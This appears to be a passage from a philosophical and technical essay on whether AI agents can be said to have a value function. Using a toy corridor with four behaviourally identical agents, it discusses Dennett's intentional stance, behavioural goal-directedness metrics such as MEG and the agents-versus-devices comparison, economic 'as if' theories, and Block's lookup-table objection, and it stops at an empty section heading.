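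Dennett's rule about experience, applied strictly, might separate the agents. The stored-value agent ate at both ends while it was learning, whereas the table agent has never been near the smaller meal and has had no chance to learn its size. But the rule is only a guide to finding a good interpretation, and an interpretation is good if it predicts well. Assuming that the table agent knows about both meals predicts its behavior perfectly, so it wants food if the planner does.

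### The lectern and the thermostat

This criterion may be so broad that everything counts as an agent. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. If we suppose that it is a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, we would predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because this interpretation gives us no new predictive power. We already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to fit. By contrast, the intentional strategy is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do.

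Someone who has watched the table agent for a while gains little more from the intentional strategy than the lectern's audience does. "It always goes right" already predicts every step, and mentioning food adds nothing. The strategy does help an observer who has not watched the agent yet. The layout and the agent's purpose yield three correct predictions, and random guessing would get all three right only one time in eight. That is better than the lectern but far short of a chess computer, where the strategy narrows the options in one new position after another. The same is true of the planner. It computes discounted sums, but its policy also has only three entries, so if the table agent is close to being a lectern, the planner is too.

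The case against the lectern appears to depend on what the observer already knows, which is a problem for Dennett. Robert Nozick asked him to imagine Martians so intelligent that they could predict people particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat. The intentional strategy would add nothing to their predictions, just as it adds nothing to ours about the lectern, so it seems that for them we would not be believers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing an objective pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict every finger movement and every vibration of the vocal cords. But they would miss what these have in common with the countless other movements that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. On this reply, people still count as believers, but the lectern must fail because its behavior contains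 no such pattern, not because we already knew what it would do.

Dennett places the thermostat between the lectern and people. We might allow it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism attached to other devices could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we can attribute to it only the belief that something is too high or too low. Its states concern this room only because someone installed it here.

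Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and reduces the number of other jobs it could do without alteration. Eventually there is practically only one way to interpret its states, and we say that it has beliefs about heat. A criterion based only on behavior can therefore still put "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer. Dennett sees only differences of degree along the way, with no magic moment at which real representation begins.

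All four agents in the corridor are near the thermostat's end of this scale. The table agent's three rows could also run an elevator that always goes up. The planner is slightly harder to relocate because its calculations are accurate only where the layout is the same and the payoffs are in a ratio of 10 to 4, but those payoffs could be money or water instead of food. Behavior constrains an agent's internals only when the behavior is rich. Three correct moves require almost nothing inside an agent, which is why such different agents can all make them.

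### Compression as the test of a pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a measure that doesn't depend on what the observer knows. He considers a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones and random noise has changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message can state the rule and list the exceptions, unless there are so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it."

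Dennett also uses an example from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a single fixed rule. In principle, a few trillion of these cells could form a computer that plays chess. Someone could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of generations. An observer who recognized the chess player could instead make a prediction by working out White's best move. This second method would sometimes fail, since the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it would take far less effort.

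The corridor agent's policy takes only three bits to write down, one for each cell, and no account of hunger and discounting is shorter than that. A long record of the agent's walks does compress well, but the rule "always move right" is enough to compress it. The pattern is real, but describing it doesn't require attributing desires to the agent.

An intentional description is more useful when the policy is larger. Suppose that each end can hold any number of units of food from 0 to 99. With three starting cells, a policy that covers every combination has 30,000 situations and takes 30,000 bits to list. A line or two of code can replace the list by telling the agent to go toward the meal that is worth more after discounting, and to go right if they are equal. This rule in effect describes what the agent wants and knows, so by Dennett's criterion the policy now has a real intentional pattern.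 But an engineer could use the program to fill in a table with 30,000 rows, and an agent that read its moves from the table alone would show exactly the same pattern. Ned Block's objection to behavioral tests of intelligence uses a far larger machine of this sort.

Tyler Millhouse objects that such a criterion leaves out how an output is produced, since many procedures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Algorithms from Artifacts* gives the example of sorting a list, which can be done in so many ways that describing them takes hundreds of pages. Two sorting programs that return the same lists are equally easy to predict from outside, so a compressed description of their inputs and outputs can't show which method either of them uses. Adding another variable, such as processing time, might tell them apart, but Dennett gives no account of when data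 are rich enough to support conclusions about the things a model posits.

Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes judging how real a pattern is by how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having it. If the pattern is really there, a short program can translate the system's states into those of the model. The longer the program has to be, the less real the pattern. The Santa Fe Institute's account of the proposal mentions a dead salmon whose brain scan produced a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's points of view. The researchers had scanned the fish to show how easy it is to read too much into such data.

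Millhouse's earlier paper, *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), applies a similar idea to computers. An interpretation translates physical states into states of an abstract machine, and inputs to that machine into physical interventions. Whatever the abstract machine would do under other conditions must correspond to something the physical machine would do. Among interpretations that meet this requirement, simpler ones are better.

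These criteria separate the agents that Dennett's criterion treats alike. Interpreting the planner as computing values takes little more than a list of which memory location holds the figure for which cell. The counterfactuals also hold. If an engineer changed the stored reward for the right-hand meal from 10 to 3, the planner would compute 2.43 for going right from cell 2, compare it with 4 and turn left. Interpreting the table agent as making the same comparison would require writing the figures 8.1 and 4 into the interpretation itself, because the agent doesn't contain them. It also has no stored reward for the engineer to change. The light-follower's sensor readings would be easy to translate into values in the present corridor, but they fail the counterfactual test because they don't depend on the food.

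Dennett could accept all this and deny that it counts against him. *Real Patterns* includes a second set of frames with nearly the same bars, made by an almost opposite process. The first set was made by adding noise to sharp bars, and the second by taking blurred clusters of dots and sharpening them through repeated majority votes among neighboring dots. Dennett argues that it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bars, even with good evidence about which process produced a frame. He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort. So Millhouse's criterion refutes the claim that all four agents compute the same values, but Dennett never needed that claim. It does not refute the claim that they have the same desires, if having a desire doesn't require computing anything in particular. But people who ask whether an AI system has a value function often want to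 know what it computes, and they can't learn that from Dennett's criterion.

### Equally good interpretations

If the best interpretation determines what an agent wants, two interpretations might tie for best. Dennett accepted this in 1981 but thought it made little practical difference for people. He borrowed an analogy with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions will both make sense of it. Likewise, people do so many different things that two radically different interpretations of someone's whole life are very unlikely to tie for best.

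Ten years later he took the possibility more seriously. In *Real Patterns*, two observers called Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and each treats their own mispredictions as noise. Each is sometimes right where the other is wrong, and nothing in the record would help either improve. They may disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. If Brown predicts that she will and she does, Dennett says, this doesn't prove Brown had the better interpretation, because Brown has been wrong on other occasions. Both patterns can be real, and no further fact about Ella settles which beliefs are really hers.

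Donald Davidson, who also held that interpretation leaves some choices open, thought this no more troubling than being able to describe the same temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett considers the analogy flawed because Brown and Jones can make different predictions, a difference that switching temperature scales can't produce.

Both kinds of case bear on the corridor. Doubling every reward only changes the scale, but some of the many rewards that fit "always right" seem to differ in more than units. The agent may want the food, or want light, or have a shaped reward under which cell 4 is the worst cell instead of the best. Under each of these interpretations the agent takes the same step from any given cell, so no bet on its moves in this corridor could tell them apart. In the code-breaking analogy, the agent's behavior is a three-letter message, and watching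 for longer only repeats it.

Requiring successful prediction eliminates some candidates. Amin and Singh showed that no experiment can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but such a reward predicts nothing, so Dennett can reject it as a poor interpretation of an agent that walks right every time. He can also reject Armstrong and Mindermann's suggestion that the agent hates food and plans as badly as possible, because the intentional strategy starts by assuming that the agent is rational. Both arguments follow from what Dennett means by a desire, not from any new fact about the agent.

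One could rule out more interpretations by attributing only the desires that the agent ought to have. Food is a more natural desire for an animal than a reward with an odd shaping term, because evolution explains why animals want food. For a machine, the designer's purpose might serve as a similar explanation. But these considerations depend on the agent's history rather than its moves, and two agents with the same policy can have different histories. The three interpretations might also predict different moves in another corridor, where the lamp and the food are at opposite ends. If they predict the agent's behavior equally well wherever it is placed, Dennett's view implies that there is no fact about which of them gives the agent's real desires.

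Under Dennett's intentional stance, all four agents have the same desires, because any interpretation that predicts one agent's behavior predicts the others' equally well. But the interpretations that predict this behavior differ in the values they give the three cells, and even in how they rank them. Anyone who attributes one particular value function to an agent is therefore choosing among many descriptions that fit, either for convenience or for reasons other than the agent's behavior.

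A footnote in *Real Patterns* describes a similar case, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. The noisy walker steps right nine times in ten. One observer says it wants the larger meal and makes a mistake on the tenth step. Another says it also likes variety, so the tenth step is not a mistake. Both observers make the same predictions, and on Dennett's view, if nothing else favors either description, neither is wrong.

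### "As if" in economics

Economists often say that people choose as if they were maximizing a utility function. The phrase is associated with Milton Friedman. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) names him among the pioneers of behaviorism, which it defines as the view that preferences and beliefs in a theory only redescribe what people do. Mentalism is the view that they are real phenomena, no less so than electrons. An economist might explain a man's trip from his office to a coffee shop by his preference for coffee and his belief that the shop sells it. Behaviorists and mentalists can both accept this explanation and still disagree about whether "preference" and "belief" refer to anything in the man.

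In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical form of behaviorism in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. As Dietrich and List summarize their position, only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory. The theory's content consists only of its implications for choice, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Their position also holds that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function.

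By this standard, all accounts of "always right" are equivalent, whether they cite food, light or shaped rewards, so there is no question of which is correct. Dennett reaches a similar conclusion about the corridor, but for a different reason. He thinks a system really has desires if the intentional strategy predicts it well, because a desire is just a suitable pattern in behavior. On the "as if" reading, by contrast, an economist who assigns the table agent a utility function makes no claim about its desires, so finding only a table inside the agent would not refute the economist.

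Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a science is different from its subject matter. Archaeologists study broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. The evidence can also change, since better instruments make new things observable. An economist who refuses to look at anything but choices is like a biologist who refuses to use a microscope. Dietrich and List also see no reason to require that every theory describe the maximization of something. Some psychologists explain choices by simple rules of thumb, and whether those explanations are better is an empirical question. For example, the best account of how the light-follower moves leaves out food.

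Dietrich and List recommend believing in whatever our best theories say exists, unless there is independent reason to doubt them. For the corridor, this suggests that the planner and the table agent differ after all. Once we can read their memories, the best theory of the planner includes values that it computes and compares, and the best theory of the table agent doesn't. Dietrich and List also reject the demand to describe everyone in terms of neurons or transistors, because they think explanations in terms of the mind belong to a higher level than explanations in terms of the brain.

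A mentalist doesn't have to treat every number in a utility function as real. Choices under risk determine the standard utility function only up to its unit and zero point, and Dietrich and List note that most economists see no fact about which version is correct. When two theories fit the same choices, a mentalist has to ask whether some new kind of evidence could decide between them. If none could, even in principle, the mentalist may have to accept, as Dennett does, that there is no fact about which theory is correct.

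Schipper (2009) objects to Gul and Pesendorfer on narrower grounds, arguing that standard economics already has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, so it needs other evidence. Mentalism has critics too. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, argues that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioral answers, because if functionalism is right, hypotheses about mental states become hypotheses about how inputs lead to outputs. The planner and the table agent have the same inputs and outputs in the corridor, so a mentalist who wants to tell them apart has to show that the causal role of a preference includes what happens between input and output.

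## Measuring how well a value function fits behavior

On Dennett's account, a system has a desire if attributing the desire predicts its behavior well. To calculate how well, we have to decide how an agent with a given goal would act and which rival prediction to compare that with. The choice of rival matters as much as the choice of goal. Depending on the rival, the four walkers are either almost certainly agents or have at most a 50% chance of being agents.

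### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. A "device" is any function that maps the history so far directly to probabilities for the next action. An "agent" is a utility function plus the assumption that the system usually takes an action with the highest value, doing so with probability 1 − ε and taking some other action with probability ε.

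The observer doesn't know which device or which goal is the right one, so each side is a weighted average over many candidates:

M_d = Σ w_d P(actions | observations, device d)

M_g = Σ w_u P(actions | observations, goal u)

The observer gives the two sides equal odds at the start. Bayes' rule then yields the output, the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

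Suppose an observer of the corridor sees ten walks from cell 2, thirty steps in all, every one to the right. The candidate goals are the left-hand meal and the right-hand meal. The device has a separate, unknown probability of going right in each cell. If all values of such a probability are equally likely at first, a run of n steps to the right has probability 1/(n + 1). The device description has three of these unknowns and ten steps for each, so M_d is 1/11³, or 1/1,331. The agent description has one unknown, ε, and thirty steps for it, so M_g is 1/31. The probability of an agent is about 0.98. It is the same for the table agent, because the calculation uses only the steps.

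Now let the device have a single probability of going right, whatever the cell. It too has one unknown, M_d rises to 1/31, and the odds return to even. The observer also can't tell which meal the agent wants. Since ε can be anything up to 1, a walker that wants the left-hand meal and errs at every step explains the record exactly as well as one that wants the right-hand meal. (With more than two actions this tie breaks, because "it always errs" no longer says which wrong action to expect.)

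Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, moving a triangle along paths they chose. Their device responds only to its last action and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 possible contexts. Their agent knows the map and wants one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each description's probability, so a lower number means a more probable description, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

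| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Toward one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favors an agent by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's, because very few simple reflexes would reach that balloon at all. For the path that changes destination, the analysis allowed the goal to switch partway. Without that allowance, the agent's figure was 92.1 and the comparison favored the device.

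The wall-follower is a less convincing case. One might say that it wants to avoid walls, and Orseau and colleagues reply that this description becomes less appealing once we see how simple the reflex is. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the reflex.

A fully general version would replace the short list with an average over every computable device, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, a scheme due to Ray Solomonoff. However, those programs include planners with goals written into them. A device description can therefore imitate any agent description by adding the planner's code, which has a fixed length, and that length limits how strong the evidence for an agent can get. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalizes running time, which lowers the weight of devices that plan. Agent descriptions are not penalized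 for planning time, so everything may then look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for each bit of the goal's description. The behavior does not determine how large that penalty should be.

### Improvement over a random guess

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler baseline, a uniform guess among the available actions. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much a goal improves prediction over this guess. Computing MEG requires a policy or a set of trajectories, a utility function U, and an environment in which one can run other policies.

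A goal alone doesn't predict behavior, because agents differ in competence. For each expected utility that some policy attains, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that attains it, on the ground that anything less random would build in an unsupported assumption. In a Markov decision process these policies have the form

π_β(a|s) = exp(β Q_β(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_β(s, a')).

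Q_β is a version of Q that allows for the agent's own later randomness, and β measures competence. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, a large β makes it nearly perfect, and a negative β makes it seek low utility. MEG uses whichever β predicts best. With k actions to choose from at each step,

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π Σ [ ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/k) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions. Imagine a mouse that makes one choice, left or right, and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β also gives 80 percent. The average log probability of the mouse's choice is then −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69.

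To find β, the algorithm starts with a guess and computes π_β by a smoothed form of value iteration. It then compares the utility of π_β with that of the real policy, raising β if the real policy does better and lowering it if the real policy does worse. Accuracy is a concave function of β, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. For an optimal agent, β grows without limit, and the computed score approaches the true one without reaching it.

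"Always right" is the only optimal policy in the corridor if the utility includes the discount. With a large β, the predicted probability of each step is therefore close to one, compared with one half for guessing. The gain is ln 2, about 0.69 nats per decision (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), or 2.08 for the three steps from cell 2. With two actions, no policy can gain more, because a probability cannot exceed one. The table agent, the light-follower, the stored-value agent and the planner all score 0.69, since the formula contains π but not what produces it.

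The score is the same under the shaped reward that makes cell 4 the worst place to be instead of the best, because walking right is still the only optimal policy. Noise in the behavior wouldn't help distinguish the two rewards, because shaping only adds a constant to the total from each starting cell, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility or multiplying it by any nonzero number leaves MEG unchanged. That number can be negative, so an agent that hates food and plans as badly as possible also scores 0.69. They mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than random, but for simplicity they don't do this. MEG does exclude a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies earn the same under that reward, so the most random of them is the coin toss itself and the gain is zero.

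### When nobody knows the utility function

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any utility function in a given class achieves. A neural network can represent the class, and gradient steps adjust its weights and β together. This search may miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

The class of utility functions must not be too broad. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as states. This restriction doesn't help in a world as small as the corridor, where each of the eight deterministic policies is the only optimal one for some assignment of rewards to cells. For example, an agent that moves back and forth forever between cells 2 and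 3 gets the full 0.69 per decision under a utility function that rewards cell 2.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent must reach the top right corner while a wind pushes it toward a cliff along the top row. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward. Policies that took a random action with probability ε scored far less: 2.4 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2 at ε = 0.5. The drop is probably steep because π_β rarely makes a costly mistake, whereas these policies step off the cliff as readily as they take a harmless detour. When the utility function was found by search instead of fixed as the true reward, they scored 26.1 and 2.9.

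A second experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. Success at an easier task is weaker evidence against chance, and the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. The score for an unknown utility stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was optimal for. With one goal square, the search found a score of 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, which suggests that it missed the best utility function.

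One of their theorems bears on the difference between wanting food and wanting reward. If an agent's decisions affect a target only through intermediate variables, and utility can be any function of those variables, the agent scores at least as high for them as for the target. In the corridor, the agent's steps affect its reward only through the cells it enters, so its MEG with respect to position is at least as high as its MEG with respect to reward. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the outcome, but it also means that we can't use the score to separate a means from an end.

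### Any deterministic policy has a goal

Both methods work only because someone limits the goals, the environment or both. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) examine what happens without limits. They represent behavior by a transducer, which gives a probability distribution over outputs and then, depending on the input and the output it has just produced, becomes another transducer. This definition refers to itself and has no starting case, but a branch of mathematics called coinduction makes it rigorous. A transducer covers the responses to every possible sequence of inputs and leaves out internal states. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which also notes that different machines can have the same transducer. The four walkers, for example, have the same transducer if the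 input is the cell number.

In this framework, a policy is a transducer from sensor readings to actions. A teleo-environment is a transducer from actions to sensor readings that also emits a signal at each step, either "success" or "nothing," which the system never sees. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment is then a permissible attribution, meaning that one can consistently say the system believes it lives in that world and wants success there, regardless of its real surroundings.

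The main result is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. A policy that randomizes is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so are those policies, which means the mixture is not uniquely optimal. Conversely, for any deterministic policy, one can construct an environment where any departure from the policy removes all further chance of success. For "always right," success can occur with probability one half at each step until the agent first steps left, and never after that. If every sequence of sensor readings can occur in this environment, only "always right" is optimal. The same construction works for a stone, whose only behavior is to do nothing.

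McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to the comparison of agents with devices, since being optimal for something doesn't distinguish a special class of behavior. Orseau and colleagues can answer that their probability explicitly depends on an observer's priors, and that a sensible observer gives little weight to a world tailored to one policy. Whether a system is judged an agent or a device then depends on those priors, and the theorem doesn't establish which priors are sensible. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank attributions, even though Dennett's idea depends on some being more useful than others.

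A second result is that behavior may not determine what a system believes. Suppose a system's first step succeeds nine times in ten. Success takes it to room X and failure takes it to room Y, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y. Only the first success counts, so the best policy is always to take B, because the system still needs a success only if it is in Y. An observer could explain everything it does by saying that it is convinced it is in Y, or by saying that it knows it is probably in X but has no use for a second success.

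McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any exchange of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update, which they call value-laden filtering, assumes that success has not yet occurred. One can also always switch to a different attribution, in which success occurs at most once, and update it by Bayes' rule as usual.

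Real systems have limited memory, so the framework also allows a policy to be optimal within a restricted class. Under such a restriction, random behavior can be optimal. In a version of a classic puzzle, a driver must leave a highway at the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. Always leaving and never leaving both fail. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds one time in four, which is the best a driver without memory can do. To recognize when random behavior serves a goal in this way, an observer has to know how much memory the system has, which is a fact about its internals.

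### A classifier for goal-directed policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count how many goals a policy would serve instead of looking for the best one. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One picks an action for each state blindly. The other picks a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal or nearly so for it. The score is

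G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions).

In the corridor, choosing actions at random produces the policy "always right" one time in eight, so G is eight times the probability that random rewards lead to it. Larger problems have too many possible rewards to enumerate, so Xu and Rivera generate policies both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. They convert p, the classifier's estimated probability that a policy came from random rewards, into the score p/(1 − p). A variant puts rewards on only a few states to represent simple goals.

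In random environments of ten states, the most informative feature was whether the policy stays in the same state, which optimal policies tend to avoid. A harder test used a simulated taxi that collects and delivers passengers. Xu and Rivera expected policies from a tree search, a form of planning, to rate higher than policies read off stored Q values. The classifier, which received only the actions each policy chose, rated the two about the same, though with less confidence for the planners. Xu and Rivera also altered 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The rating hardly changed, which they count as evidence that the classifier was not generalizing properly.

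Only their experiment with a language model examined the model's internals. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, correcting some on every token of a text and others on a single random token. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could then distinguish the two kinds of training in models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models corrected on ten tokens in between. This shows that the training signal leaves a recognizable trace. The experiment doesn't test whether models trained on a sparse signal are goal-directed. That inference relies on an analogy with sparse rewards.

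### Coarse goals, missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such number measures an objective property of a system. Much of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Each added condition defines a new goal, and ordinary behavior seldom distinguishes it from the old one. In the corridor, "food," "ten units of food" and "being in cell 5" all score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, saying that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables and measures the evidence those variables provide about goal-directedness.

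The same concession also resolves another example, a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid that has none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG is zero, the same as for a mouse that wanders aimlessly. This score is correct if zero means "no evidence in this grid," though it would be a serious error if zero meant "no goal." Even when correct, it is of little use to someone who wants to know what the mouse is after. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's capabilities separately and judge its behavior against the best it could do with them. They think this could handle cases in which the agent lacks the means to reach its goal.

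With two mice, MEG is hard to compute. If they compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on how the other decides. When one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers solutions, but they require assumptions about what each mouse knows and whether the two cooperate, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could instead fix one mouse's policy, including its reactions to the other mouse, and treat it as part of the other mouse's environment. MEG then has a definite value, but only relative to that particular rival.

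Looking inside the system also has problems. Different mechanisms can implement the same goal, so a probe that recognizes one may miss another. A goal may also lie partly outside the agent, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Whether the light-follower is pursuing the food likewise depends on how far one counts the lamp's placement as part of its goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to recognize the task from the raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, but they acknowledge that the classifiers may have been at fault. Xu and Rivera read activations instead, which are often easier to interpret than weights.

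They also anticipate the reply that a measure can be useful without being objective, and they largely accept it, as long as users state the assumptions and apply the measure only in suitable settings. They prefer to watch how goal-directed behavior develops in simulations of many agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) responds to such objections by combining behavioral tests with probes of a model's internal states.

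### Tables, heuristics and planners

A behavioral score can separate a heuristic from a planner when the two act differently. Suppose the larger meal is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor each day, while the lamp stays on the right. The light-follower's first step from cell 3 is now unrelated to the larger meal's location. Its MEG for that step is zero with respect to the larger meal and still 0.69 with respect to the lamp. For the planner, the two values are reversed.

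No score of this kind can distinguish the planner from a table of its moves. The 30,000-row table that covers every combination of meals would have the same MEG as the planner. The comparison with devices would give a probability close to 1 that the table is an agent, because a device description that treats every row separately has 30,000 unknowns, while the agent description has only one, ε.

Orseau and colleagues accept verdicts of this sort. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, includes a network that can choose strong moves without any search. They hold that this network still strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. On this view, the probability that a system is an agent indicates how much a goal shortens the description of its behavior, so replacing the planner with the table would not change that probability.

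## Functionalism and the lookup table objection

Replacing a planner with a complete table of its moves leaves every behavioral score unchanged, yet many people feel that the planner might want something and the table can't. Functionalism can explain this reaction because it defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads the agent to do. On this view, whether two agents share a value function depends partly on what happens inside them between registering a cell and taking a step.

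### Why behavior alone doesn't define a desire

Functionalism developed in response to the problems of behaviorism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* traces that movement to John B. Watson, who proposed in 1913 that psychologists give up introspection and study outward behavior. Philosophical behaviorists turned this method into a theory of what mental words mean. For them, to want an ice cream cone is to be disposed to do certain things, such as grasping a cone when offered one.

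Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) recounts the most influential objection to this theory, which came from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. A woman who wants an ice cream cone won't take one if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if she would rather not owe a favor to the person offering it. No particular behavior follows from the desire alone, so a definition of the desire has to mention her beliefs and other desires, which behaviorists hoped to define in terms of behavior. The behavior of the planner in the corridor also depends on more than its rewards. It values the right-hand meal at 10 and walks right, but if its map had the directions reversed, it would walk left with the same rewards.

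If behavior depends on a whole group of mental states, different groups can produce the same behavior. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, and one can also imagine perfect pretenders who show pain but feel none. Even ordinary descriptions of behavior tend to assume something about the mind. In a later text, assigned in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block points out that the motions of throwing could be a dance to shake off ants if they had a different mental cause.

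Functionalists define a desire partly by how it interacts with other mental states. Roughly, a desire for ice cream is the state that makes a person take the cone when she also believes it is ice cream and has no stronger desire against taking it. This definition applies only to something with internal states that interact, whereas a behaviorist definition can apply to anything that moves.

### Block's conversation machine

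Behaviorism seems more promising as an account of intelligence than of desire. People can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block therefore builds the best behaviorist definition of intelligence he can before arguing against it.

Block starts from the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Under this test, whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on how perceptive the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father," and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge might also reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block removes the judge and requires only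 that the replies be sensible, granting for the sake of argument that behaviorists can define "sensible" without mentioning minds. He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a person who is paralyzed or playing dumb can still think. Under the revised definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block describes a machine that satisfies this definition. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine looks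 for conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A more compact version stores a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge might say.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can name the colleague who thought of it. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The brilliance of the games is no evidence that the man is brilliant. Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, rather than merely displaying its designers'. The lookup machine, he thinks, is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because its replies come from somebody else. It would be just as unintelligent if it had come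 into existence by cosmic accident, with no authors.

Block concludes that psychologism is true, meaning that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. He extends the argument from conversation to behavior in general by supposing that an intelligent creature's senses could register only finitely many inputs, as a camera with black and white dots does. Programmers could then in principle list a suitable movement for every possible history of inputs.

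A functionalist can accept this conclusion. Block's doubts about functionalism concern a different case, in which a crowd of tiny people inside a robot reproduces all the causal relations among a person's mental states. His conversation machine doesn't reproduce those relations, so it refutes only what the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson call input-output functionalism, the view that the right inputs and outputs are enough for a mind.

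### The machine's size

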